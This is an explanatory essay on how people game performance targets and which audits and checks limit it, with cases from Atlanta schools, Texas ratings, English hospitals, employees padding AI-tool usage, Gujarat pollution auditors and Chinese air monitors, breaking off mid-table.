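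The worst case was Parks Middle School. Between 2005 and 2006, the share of eighth graders who met the state standard in math rose from 24 to 86 percent. According to the investigators, a new principal had recruited a teacher who cut open the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied them, and resealed the plastic with a lighter. A small group, which grew every year, changed answers after each day's testing. The school's testing coordinator would not have allowed this, so the principal once took him out for a retirement lunch while the others changed answers. The teacher photographed the coordinator's office beforehand so that he could put everything back. The share of the school's classes with suspicious erasures fell from 89.5 percent in 2009 to 4 percent in 2010, after press coverage and with state monitors visiting some of the district's schools.

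#### Targets that grew with the lies

Almost every teacher who confessed mentioned pressure to meet targets. The district set these for each school and grade, mainly from the previous year's results, and expected the weakest schools to improve fastest. Schools that met 70 percent of their targets earned bonuses of $50 to $2,000 per employee. Investigators thought the fear of dismissal or humiliation mattered much more than the money. The superintendent, Beverly Hall, replaced 90 percent of the principals during her tenure. One principal made a teacher with low scores crawl under a table at a staff meeting.

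This was a ratchet in which false results counted as real ones, so each false gain made the next year's target harder to reach honestly. Suppose 60 percent of a school's pupils truly meet the standard, the true figure rises by one point a year, and the target rises by three. In the first year, the school can reach the target by falsifying the results of 2 percent of its pupils. By the fifth year it has to falsify 10 percent, and if it reported honestly that year, its pass rate would appear to fall from 72 percent to 65 percent. A Soviet manager with a hidden reserve could use it to meet a higher target, but these schools had no reserve.

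The false scores also hurt pupils. The Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011) states that thousands of children missed out on remedial teaching because their scores were too high to qualify. At Harper Archer Middle School, the principal, who had refused to cheat, noticed that new pupils had excellent scores from elementary school but were several grade levels behind. He had to improve on those false scores. When he raised the problem at a meeting in 2008, other principals complained. His supervisor reprimanded him and later told him that she would not renew his contract.

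The investigators blamed the cheating on the way the district used targets and on its habit of punishing people who reported it. They took no position on whether targets themselves are a good idea. They concluded that Hall and her senior staff knew or should have known about the cheating. The district had received warnings by early 2006 and ignored them.

### Texas pupils as adults

Without external tests, information about pupils would still be unreliable, because schools would usually judge them by grades that teachers assign and nobody else checks. A teacher who wants to avoid an argument with parents can raise a grade much more easily than a principal can tamper with sealed tests. Before its 1996 reform, Chicago practiced "social promotion", moving pupils up a grade regardless of what they had learned, so a place in sixth grade was weak evidence that a child could do fifth-grade work.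 Even an inflated test score may be better evidence of what a pupil has learned.

There is also evidence that pressure on schools can produce real learning. Deming and colleagues list several multi-state studies that found gains on tests with no stakes attached, where coaching should matter less. Their own study avoids the problem of inflated scores by using state records of pupils' later college attendance and earnings. It follows nearly 900,000 pupils in five cohorts that entered Texas high schools between 1995 and 1999.

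Texas rated each school Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary. The rating depended on the school's worst result in any subject for any large enough ethnic or income group, which was nearly always in math. To be Acceptable, a school needed a pass rate of 25 percent in 1995, rising by five points a year to 50 percent in 2000. A school could therefore be safe one year and in danger the next without any change in its pupils. Deming and colleagues compared pupils at the same school in safe and dangerous years, allowing for their earlier scores and backgrounds.

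Pupils whose school was in danger of a Low-Performing rating were later 0.6 percentage points more likely to attend a four-year college and earned about 1 percent more at age 25. Nearly all the benefit went to pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam. Similar pupils did worse at schools that had a chance of earning the Recognized rating.

| Pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of Low-Performing | School with a chance of Recognized |
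|---|---|---|
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | about +$300 | −$748 |

These effects are large for this group, since only about 10 percent of such pupils attended a four-year college and 5 percent earned a degree. The loss in earnings was larger than the gain, but the stronger schools had fewer low-scoring pupils, so the effects on this group roughly cancel out across the state.

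This is probably because the two kinds of school had different easy options. Schools hoping to be Recognized were small, averaging 114 pupils in a grade, few of whom were failing. Some of these schools moved weak pupils into special education, where their scores did not count. A low-scoring pupil's chance of being newly placed there rose from about 2 percent to more than 4 percent. These pupils then took easier courses and learned less. Schools at risk of the lowest rating averaged 212 pupils in a grade, many of whom were failing.

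Suppose both schools are about five percentage points short of their target pass rates. The small school, where 86 of 114 pupils in the grade pass, can reach 80 percent by exempting seven of those who fail. The large school, where 96 of 212 pass, would have to exempt 20 to reach 50 percent. Gaming was harder for the large schools, so they put more effort into teaching. Their pupils took more math courses, which seems to account for most of the later gains in degrees and earnings.

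The study compares schools under more and less pressure within one system. This comparison cannot detect any effect that the ratings had on every school, so it cannot show whether Texas pupils would have been better off without ratings. The earnings records also exclude people who left the state. But schools cannot falsify what their former pupils earn at 25. College attendance and earnings also showed no sign of rising before a school came under threat, which makes it more likely that the threat caused the improvement.

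In Education Next, Deming and three co-authors suggest that governments should enforce a minimum standard for schools, much as regulators do for food and drugs, and stop ranking the schools that meet it. But Chicago's probation rule was also a minimum standard, and cheating in the weakest classes rose after it began. Even so, Jacob and Levitt detected serious cheating in only about one class in 20. Most teachers under the same pressure apparently responded in other ways, and in Texas at least some taught more math.

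## How gaming spreads among people who do not coordinate

The Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets had no common plan, as far as anyone knows, and neither did the English ambulance trusts that "corrected" their response times. When officials stop one such practice, another often takes its place, as if someone were directing the resistance. *Distributed adversariality* is undirected resistance to a controller by many agents who each adapt for their own reasons.

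### Passive, selection-driven and strategic harm

Suppose many hospitals report waiting times that are too short, and the government sends inspectors to check one record in ten.

The false times may come from a badly designed computer form, which will produce the same errors whether or not anyone checks, until a programmer fixes it. Harm like this, which does not adapt to countermeasures, is *passive*. Bevan and Hood distinguish such measurement faults from gaming. English emergency departments certainly had these faults, since most of the systems that recorded waits were older than the targets, and some were more than ten years old.

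Harm is *selection-driven* if it adapts because the variants that survive multiply, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. In a hypothetical case, clerks at different hospitals have picked up different habits of entering times, and none of them thinks of it as cheating. Inspectors catch some of these habits, and the managers of those hospitals lose their jobs. Managers whose clerks have habits that escape the check win promotion, move to larger hospitals and train new staff in the procedures they know. After some years, false times may be as common as before and harder to detect, though nobody has tried to evade the inspectors.

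Harm is *strategic* if agents anticipate what the controller will do. For example, a manager who learns which records the inspectors will read can correct those before the first visit and leave the rest as they are.

How quickly gaming appears is a clue to whether it comes from selection or strategy. Selection usually takes a while because it depends on who leaves, who gets promoted and whose methods others copy, whereas a strategic agent can respond on the day a target is announced. Target regimes tend to mix the two, because one person invents a trick and many others learn it. Some of the junior staff who altered English waiting lists were following an established procedure, and some American schedulers entered false "desired dates" because someone had told them to. Whoever started these practices may have known what they were for, but a new clerk could learn them as the normal way to book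 an appointment.

### Why honest providers may start to game

Bevan and Hood's four types of public servant differ in how they would treat the inspectors. Their example of "saints" is St George's, an English hospital trust that in 2000 twice drew attention to bad results in its own heart and lung transplant program and suspended the work before the government could withdraw its status as a transplant center. Their example of "honest triers" is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which in the 1990s had a very high death rate among children undergoing heart surgery and neither announced the problem nor tried to conceal the evidence. The family doctors who stopped booking appointments more than 48 hours ahead were "reactive gamers". The "rational maniac" is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998 and seems to have been able to stop when he thought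 he was under suspicion.

A government that relies on targets has to assume that saints and honest triers are common, and that not many of them will start gaming in response. Bevan and Hood doubt the second assumption because of what they call a "Gresham's law" of reactive gaming. Under the original law, bad money drives out good because people spend their debased coins and keep the sound ones. Similarly, honest providers under targets learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and begin to game as well.

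The pressure to misreport can grow as more people do it. In an invented example, ten hospitals each treat 90 percent of patients on time, and the ministry criticizes any hospital below the average. If one falsely reports 95 percent, the average rises to 90.5 and the nine honest hospitals fall half a point behind. If five do it, the honest ones are 2.5 points behind, and if nine do it, the last honest hospital is 4.5 points behind. The managers with the weakest objections give in first, which adds to the pressure on the others.

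A fixed target creates less of this pressure. When one ambulance trust falsely reported that it had reached 75 percent of urgent calls in time, a neighboring trust at 74 percent was no further from the target than before. The neighboring trust would suffer only if ministers believed the false report and either decided the target was easy or raised it. Atlanta's school district did raise its targets because of false scores, and the middle school principal who refused to cheat lost his job.

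Bevan and Hood thought the star ratings had increased the share of English health care organizations that gamed, but they based this judgment on scattered inquiries. They also cited Joseph Berliner's observation that the Soviet Union had "heroic periods," which he considered exceptional, when many people gave planners honest information. If that is right, a drift toward gaming is common but not inevitable.

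### Bad methods without bad intentions

Most scientists presumably want to discover the truth, but universities often judge them by how many papers they publish, and competition has pushed that number up. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by France's national research center, the CNRS, averaged 22 publications in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) used a computer model to test whether such competition could ruin research methods even if no scientist cheated or deliberately cut corners.

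The model contains 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. A lab's *power*, W, is its chance of detecting a hypothesis that is true. Its *effort*, e, ranges from 1 to 100 and stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives. The chance that it wrongly confirms a false hypothesis is:

false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

Careful work is also slower. In each period a lab starts a new study with a probability of 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With power at 80 percent, these rules imply the following results for one lab over 100 periods:

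| Effort | False positive rate | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The most careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it tests more hypotheses, but readers cannot tell which of its findings are true.

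In Smaldino and McElreath's model, one lab closes at the end of each period, usually an old one. A new lab replaces it and copies the methods of the most successful of ten labs drawn at random, with an occasional small change in effort. These changes are as likely to raise effort as to lower it. All labs began with an effort of 75, but over a million periods effort fell to very low levels and false findings multiplied. No lab decides to be careless, but labs that happen to become less careful publish more, so more new labs copy them.

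Smaldino and McElreath then added a countermeasure. Labs could repeat one another's studies and always publish the result, for half the credit of a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained from publishing it. Replications gradually rose from 1 percent of studies to about 8 percent, but effort still collapsed. When half of all studies had to be replications, effort declined more slowly but fell just as low.

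A simpler version of the model shows why such a harsh penalty failed. With enough replication, careful labs scored higher than careless ones on average, but the careless labs whose errors happened to go unexposed scored highest of all. New labs copied the top performers, so careless methods spread. An organization that promotes only its highest scorers runs the same risk, even if its audits leave the typical employee worse off for gaming.

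A model like this shows that selection could be enough, but it is harder to tell whether it has happened in real science. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite decades of warnings. Selection would explain that, but so would scientists knowingly running small studies because they cost less. Smaldino and McElreath think both happen and say there isn't enough evidence to tell them apart. They also point out that scientists' careers depend on more than how many papers they publish. Selection would favor careful labs if hiring committees rewarded rigor enough.

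### From teachers to pupils

People also copy those in authority, although a study of Israeli schools suggests they react to how they have been treated as well. Final grades in Israel's school-leaving exams are usually the average of a school score and a national exam score. The education ministry treats a very large gap between the two as a breach of the grading rules, and penalizes a school if its school scores in an exam average more than 20 points above the national exam score or more than 12 below.

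Lavy and Shayo (2026), in *When Teachers Break the Rules*, asked whether pupils cheat more after their teachers break grading rules. They counted grading as too lenient or too harsh if the gap reached 10 points, a stricter standard than the ministry's own. Their data cover 362,488 students and about 3.7 million exams, and show which exams the ministry disqualified for cheating (about 0.5 percent). They compared exams taken by the same student to see whether disqualification was more likely in subjects that the school had graded too harshly or leniently the year before. Differences in general honesty between students therefore cannot explain the results.

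Harsh grading raised the chance of disqualification by about 0.25 percentage points, which is half the usual rate. Lenient grading made no clear difference on average, but it had opposite effects in different communities. The next table shows the change in percentage points. It uses the share of local people with one of the four most common surnames as a sign of how close-knit a community is.

| Community | After lenient grading | After harsh grading |
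|---|---|---|
| Four surnames cover less than half of residents | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| Four surnames cover more than half | −0.79 | +2.40 |

Lavy and Shayo argue that students imitate teachers who break rules, but also repay good treatment with good behavior and bad treatment with bad. After harsh grading, both motives lead to more cheating. After lenient grading, the two motives conflict, and in close-knit communities the wish to return the favor is stronger.

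The close-knit communities account for less than 3 percent of the exams, so their large figures are imprecise, and the figures for the other communities are only marginally significant. Another possible explanation is that students learn to cheat from older friends. If last year's students cheated on the national exam without getting caught, their national scores would be too high and their teachers would look harsh. This year's students might then learn from them and cheat in the same subject. Where few students cheated, the national scores would be lower and teachers would look more lenient. Comparing a student's own exams does not rule this out, because the habit could be limited to one subject at one school. Under either explanation, cheating would spread from one group to the next without anyone planning it.

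### Employees who inflate their use of AI

In 2025 and 2026 many companies began to track how much their employees used AI tools, and the gaming that followed is one of the cases best documented from the start. A large medical-device company in China opened an AI assistant to its roughly 5,000 non-production employees in March 2025, but only 14.8 percent tried it in the first month. The company then required each of them to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

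In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) obtained the text and time of every query. The rule got people to try the assistant, and 31.2 percent of employees used it for the first time that April. But among those who used it, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Thirty-one percent of all queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

The company cut the target to 100 in July, and its branches adopted the change at different times, so the researchers could compare them. Under the lower target, employees sent 29 fewer queries a month, a drop of 30 percent. Repeats and off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the drop. Sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent. Sales had followed similar trends across branches before the change, which makes it more likely that the lower target caused the rise, although branches were not assigned to switch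 at random.

Employees who had used the assistant before anyone required it also sent fewer useless queries after the target fell, so the quota had apparently led even willing users to pad their numbers. This is more direct evidence for Bevan and Hood's "Gresham's law" than they had from English hospitals, though the stakes were much lower.

At American technology companies the usual measure of AI use was the number of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that an AI system reads or writes. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were running an AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal ranking (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told them that the ranking would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers looked at it anyway. Employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated. One cheated after managers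 complained that the employee was not using AI enough.

Amazon had dropped the ranking by mid-June, when *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use of AI. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* adds that Amazon's staff had created the ranking themselves, and that the company switched to measuring how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. By late July, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026), high token use was going out of fashion as companies saw the bills. Promotions and dismissals could hardly have spread the practice so quickly, so employees were mostly acting strategically, probably with some copying of colleagues.

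Nobody has measured how common it was for people to inflate their token use. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, call the reports of it anecdotal. They followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks and found that when an engineer's token use doubled, the number of code changes they submitted rose by only about 10 percent. Much of the other extra use may have been real work, such as research and planning, so high use by itself is poor evidence of gaming.

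### What limits each person

Most people who game a target know little about the system around them. A scheduler may know one way to enter a false date but not what other clinics do or how the government uses the total. People may also game a number without knowing whether it matters, as some Amazon employees did when they inflated their token counts to be safe.

People also have little reason to go further than a fixed target requires. At the medical-device company, the useless queries stopped at around 200 because the 201st earned nothing. A ranking has no stopping point, since somebody else can always move ahead. At Meta, which had about 85,000 employees, a similar ranking recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per person, though nobody knows how much of that was waste.

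Fear of exposure keeps false claims modest. Soviet managers who lied usually claimed to have only just met the plan, and Shipman seems to have stopped killing when he thought someone suspected him. Conscience limits many others. Some clinicians in New Zealand refused to falsify departure times, and about 19 in 20 Chicago classes showed no sign of serious cheating. These limits make gaming less extreme but harder to detect, because a small false claim is harder to tell from an honest error.

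### When small adaptations add up

If people's errors are independent, many of them cancel out. Suppose 100 hospitals misreport their average wait by about 10 minutes each, some too high and some too low. The national average will typically be wrong by only about 1 minute, because the error in an average of independent reports shrinks with the square root of the number of reports.

When hospitals are judged on the same indicator, they all have a reason to err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out in the national average. If each hospital takes 10 minutes off its reported wait, the average is 10 minutes too low, however many hospitals there are. Comparisons between hospitals would still be accurate if they all took off the same amount, but in practice some find gaming easier than others and rise in the ranking.

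The errors can also move together because of timing, for example when every hospital faces the same deadline. For *n* reports with a typical error of *s* and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the typical error in the average is:

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 hospitals each have errors of about 10 minutes, and those errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is typically wrong by about 5 minutes, and adding more hospitals barely reduces the error. The waves of Soviet plan fraud may have distorted the figures for single years in this way. People acting at the same time can also strain the work itself. Queries at the medical-device company surged toward the end of each month, which an AI assistant can probably handle. Soviet factories had a more serious problem when they all needed parts in the last days of the month.

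Small exaggerations compound when each report builds on the one below it. If a Chinese village adds 5 percent to its harvest, the commune adds 5 percent to the total it receives, and the county does the same, the final figure is almost 16 percent too high. The county in the earlier example, which grew 100,000 tons of grain and needed 75,000, would then keep about 67,400 tons after the state took its share, a tenth less than it needed.

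Links between reports can also correct errors if the same goods have to appear in two sets of books. If a province buys its neighbor's meat and reports it as its own, the national total is unchanged when the neighbor leaves that meat out, but too high when both count it. Gaming is probably most dangerous when people share an indicator, their reports are linked, and the principal acts on the result in a way that is hard to undo, as China's government did when it took the grain.

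### Whether "adversarial" is the right word

An adversary normally wants the other side to fail, and few of these people did. Bevan and Hood write that reactive gamers broadly share the goals of those who control them. The early users of the AI assistant liked it before anyone made them use it, and Smaldino and McElreath assume that all their scientists have complete integrity. Calling such people adversaries seems unfair, and it could lead a principal to look for culprits when the target is the problem. No change of target would have stopped Shipman, but at the medical-device company, halving the quota removed most of the useless queries without punishing anyone.

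The objection is right about motives, but a controller also has to predict what will happen after a countermeasure. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a penalty that would have ruined most cheats failed even though the labs were honest, because the methods that survived it spread. A principal who trusts the staff's goodwill may expect a new check to work as well in its third year as in its first, and be as badly surprised when it doesn't as one who faces real opponents. "Adversarial" therefore fairly describes how the group responds to control, as long as it isn't read as a judgment of the group's members.

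Harm can be serious even when no one is trying to deceive. Children died after heart surgery at Bristol, but the hospital did not hide its death rate, so an outsider could have found the problem by comparing its figures with those of other hospitals.

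## Which checks limit gaming

The government cannot tell what a hospital did just from the fact that it met its waiting-time target. Bevan and Hood list four possibilities, and each requires different evidence to recognize.

| What happened | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| All is well | Evidence that rules out the other three |
| The hospital neglected work that nobody measures | Records outside the target, or a visit |
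| The hospital met the target in a way that defeats its purpose | Patients' own accounts, or their later health |
| The hospital missed the target and falsified the figures | A second measurement that the hospital does not control |

An audit of the data detects only falsified figures. It would not have caught the English eye hospital that delayed follow-up appointments, because the hospital's waiting-time figures were accurate. The harm showed up in clinical incident forms, which covered all patients, including those outside any target.

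Bevan and Hood cite a count of nearly 20 bodies that regulated or assessed English health care in addition to the main ones, yet none systematically audited the figures behind the star ratings. They call this the "audit hole" and recommend a new body to supply and audit performance data. But a new auditor would help only if it had a reason to report what it found.

### Auditors whom the polluter does not pay

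The Indian state of Gujarat had outside auditors for years without getting reliable data from them. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who would measure the plants' emissions in three seasons a year and report to the state regulator. The rules limited how long an audit firm could keep a client, and the regulator could bar dishonest firms. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

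Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, came under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they reported.
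- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, only 19 percent were in that band and 59 percent were over the limit. Auditors also missed some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring the real one.

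Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or by 0.11 to 0.14 when the influence of a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group is limited. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because better data changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the data. Threats of closure and orders to cut off electricity made up less than 10 percent of the regulator's actions against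 plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70 percent where a reading was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost society $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They could not test its four parts separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work, and checks would do less if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests this part helped.

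Plants and auditors could still game the new system. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls on those days. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat readings. The colleges might also start to collude with the auditors over time.

### Collecting the data without the agent

China's central government tried to take air-quality measurement away from local governments. It judged city leaders partly on air quality, but city environmental bureaus collected the readings and could leave out the most polluted hours or report lower numbers. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) examined daily data for 2001 to 2010 and found that about half the cities reported suspicious levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) around the cut-off for an official "blue-sky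 day".

A test of this kind finds cheating only near the cut-off, but a later change in how cities reported pollution made it possible to look for cheating elsewhere. Cities connected their monitoring stations, with deadlines at the start of 2013 and 2014, to a system that sent readings to the central government in real time and raised an alert when readings from nearby stations conflicted. The equipment for measuring PM10 stayed the same, and a new reporting system should not change actual pollution on the day a city adopts it, so a jump in the reported figure that day points to earlier misreporting.

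Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings before and after that day at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35 percent of the average after the change. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. The rise was larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that switched exactly on the deadline. Other cities could have hidden their earlier cheating by switching when the air was getting cleaner.

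Misreporting varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities with enough data to analyze one by one, 33 had a clear upward jump in reported pollution. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have understated their pollution more, but understatement had no clear relationship with an index of local corruption. The false figures had probably harmed residents. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after the change, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 percent, though publicity about pollution may explain part of this.

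Some officials who could no longer edit air-quality readings tampered with the sensors instead. A common trick was to spray water near a station. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes removing it when the readings became implausibly low. In 2016 China's central government responded by handing almost all of its roughly 1,500 stations to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms itself and gave each one cities in several provinces, to make the firms less likely to form close ties with local officials.

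A city could still hire its monitoring firm for other work, such as running extra stations in industrial zones. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) compared cities' contracts with their own monitoring firm and with the other five. After the reform, the chance that a city had a contract with its own monitor in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points relative to the others, from a base of 12.5 percent. The effect came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. After a city signed such a contract, the firm's stations reported cleaner air, but satellite estimates did not change. The city also penalized polluters near the stations less often.

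Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65 and 130 percent of any improvement from the reform in cities that signed these contracts. That range is wide, and these cities were more polluted to begin with. But new contracts, lower readings and unchanged satellite data are together hard to explain without collusion. The Gujarat reform stopped plants from paying their auditors for the audit, and the Chinese reform did the same for cities that had paid for their own monitoring. An auditor also needs to have no other business with the party it audits.

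### Police records and a survey of victims

The police in England and Wales record the crimes by which the public judges them. Since the early 1980s the government has also asked a large sample of people every year or two which crimes they have suffered, including crimes they didn't report, and no police officer handles the answers.

For years the two measures moved roughly together. But between 2006–07 and 2011–12, police figures for comparable crimes fell by 33 percent, while the survey showed a fall of only 17 percent. The gap opened after independent audits of crime records ended. The national statistics office drew attention to the gap in January 2013, and that November a London constable, James Patrick, told a parliamentary committee that police were manipulating the figures. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" designation, which showed that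 the figures met the required standard, though they remained official statistics.

The police inspectorate then compared a sample of the public's reports with the crimes that officers had recorded. In November 2014 it estimated that the police were failing to record 19 percent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33 percent for violence and 26 percent for sexual offenses. Inspectors found poor training and supervision as well as pressure from targets, so gaming did not account for all the missing crimes.

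Inspections from around 2022 put the recorded share at about 92 percent, up from about 80 percent in 2014. In May 2024 the Office for Statistics Regulation found that recording had greatly improved, but had not restored the designation. Better recording also contributed to a sharp rise in recorded violence after 2014, with no similar rise in the survey, so forces that had become more honest looked as if they were losing control.

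The survey showed that the national total was unreliable, but its sample is too small to show which police station was at fault. The survey works partly because people have little to gain by influencing the answers. Campbell predicted that if governments judged local services by opinion surveys, political organizations would campaign for particular answers, and some would try the equivalent of stuffing a ballot box.

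### Random checks and hidden measures

Bevan and Hood recommend telling agents how the government will assess them, but not exactly what it will measure or when. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are switched on or what speed will trigger them. Under such a system, English hospitals could not have brought in extra staff just for the week when the government measured emergency waits.

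In Gujarat, similarly, auditors knew that one reading in five would be repeated, but not which one. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being repeated, the chance that all ten escape is about 11 percent. Tentative evidence suggests that the checks also had a wider effect. Auditors had not expected repeat readings at plants under the old system, and those who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at such plants.

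People who know the exact rule may be able to stay just inside it. After the murders by the family doctor Harold Shipman, an official inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths in doctors' practices. Applied to past records, this method would have flagged him in 1988, ten years before his last murder. Bevan and Hood argue that if Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. The system could then have missed a similar killer while placing many innocent doctors under suspicion.

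Hidden measures also hinder honest agents. A hospital that does not know what the government will measure cannot easily tell what the government wants most. Random checks avoid much of this problem because the goal can stay public. But surprise checks deter little if getting caught has few consequences. The Soviet control commission, for example, punished most plan fraud with no more than a transfer or a reprimand.

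### Adding more indicators

Another common remedy is to use several imperfect indicators, so that people cannot do well by manipulating just one. Campbell expected this to help but noted that Ridgway doubted it. Whether it works depends on how the evaluator combines the indicators. The English star ratings used about 50 kinds of targets, but a handful counted most, so hospitals still knew which ones to concentrate on.

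China's old air pollution index covered sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide as well as PM10, but PM10 determined the result more than 90 percent of the time. When the readings were automated, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and sulfur dioxide showed no clear change. Officials had apparently falsified mainly the PM10 readings, which usually determined their score. Including the other two pollutants made the index more complete but not much harder to game.

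A new indicator can also create a new distortion. Publishing surgeons' death rates is meant to protect patients from poor care, but Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that it makes surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who may have the most to gain. For a surgeon who does 100 operations a year, one more death could raise the death rate from 2 to 3 percent, so refusing one risky patient may improve the surgeon's record more than better technique would.

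An extra indicator is often most useful when no reward depends on it. The satellite data and the crime survey exposed false figures partly because local officials had no practical way to change the satellite readings or the survey results. A principal may be tempted to make such a measure the next target, which gives people a reason to corrupt it too.

### Inspectors and people on the inside

Inspection is one of the few checks that can find neglected work and targets met in ways that defeat their purpose, as well as false data. An inspector who visits a hospital can notice that patients are waiting in ambulances outside, or that a "bed" is a trolley in a hallway. Physical inspections provided some of the evidence that English ambulance trusts had altered their recorded response times. The body that accredits American hospitals continued to rely on a visit every three years, even as it tried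 to move toward continuous monitoring by indicators.

Visits also give staff a chance to tell inspectors about problems. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia which found that inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from an employee. Staff at the Bristol children's heart unit were distressed by what was happening, so a visit might have revealed the problem sooner. But inspectors are expensive and their judgments can differ. Managers can also prepare for an announced visit, which is why Bevan and Hood suggest random ones. When they wrote, English regulators were instead moving toward self-assessment and data that were already available.

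Outsiders can help even without official powers. Of the nine English trusts that had improperly altered waiting lists, four identified the problem themselves, and the other five cases were discovered only after outside pressure. In the Texarkana teaching experiment, an outside evaluator discovered that contractors were teaching the test answers. In a later, similar experiment in Seattle, the teachers' union watched for abuses. A union has an advantage over a lone employee because it has its own reasons to look for trouble and is harder to punish. Campbell wanted governments to study what had exposed such abuses and build it into new programs.

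Whistleblowers usually face retaliation. Patrick, the London constable, resigned from the police in 2014 and blamed the way the force had treated him. In Atlanta, the principal who questioned other schools' false scores lost his job. Whistleblowers therefore need someone outside their chain of command who can investigate their complaints and protect their careers. These are individual cases, so they cannot show how much gaming such protection would prevent.

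### Lowering the stakes

People have less reason to game a number if less depends on it or the target is lower, as the medical-device company found when it halved its AI quota. But weak incentives can also leave real problems unsolved, such as slow ambulances in England before the star ratings.

Officials often have to overpromise to get a new program approved, which gives them reason to fear an honest evaluation. Campbell called this the "overadvocacy trap". To make bad results less threatening, he wanted officials to argue that the problem was serious, rather than that their solution was certain to work, and to commit to trying another if it failed. Critics replied that staff would put little effort into a program whose leaders doubted it. Campbell agreed that this was a real difficulty, and he had no solution to it.

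The principal can also reward auditors for accuracy while still penalizing the organizations they audit for poor results. In Gujarat, auditors received a bonus for accuracy, so they gained nothing by making a plant look clean. The plants still faced penalties for pollution, which kept pressure on them to improve.

Bevan and Hood did not want governments to abandon targets. The alternatives, such as direct orders or grants for particular activities, had a long history and problems of their own.

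### Why fixing one target problem worsens another

Some gaming comes from the way a principal sets the level of the target, and no audit can remove it. Suppose one hospital can treat 95 percent of patients on time and another only 70 percent, and both did so last year. The government can give both a target of 85, base each target on the hospital's own past results, or mix the two:

target = (1 − w) × 85 + w × last year's result

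The weight *w* is 0 for a uniform target and 1 for a target based entirely on past results.

| *w* | Strong hospital's target | Room to slip | Weak hospital's target | Shortfall | Rise in next year's target for each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
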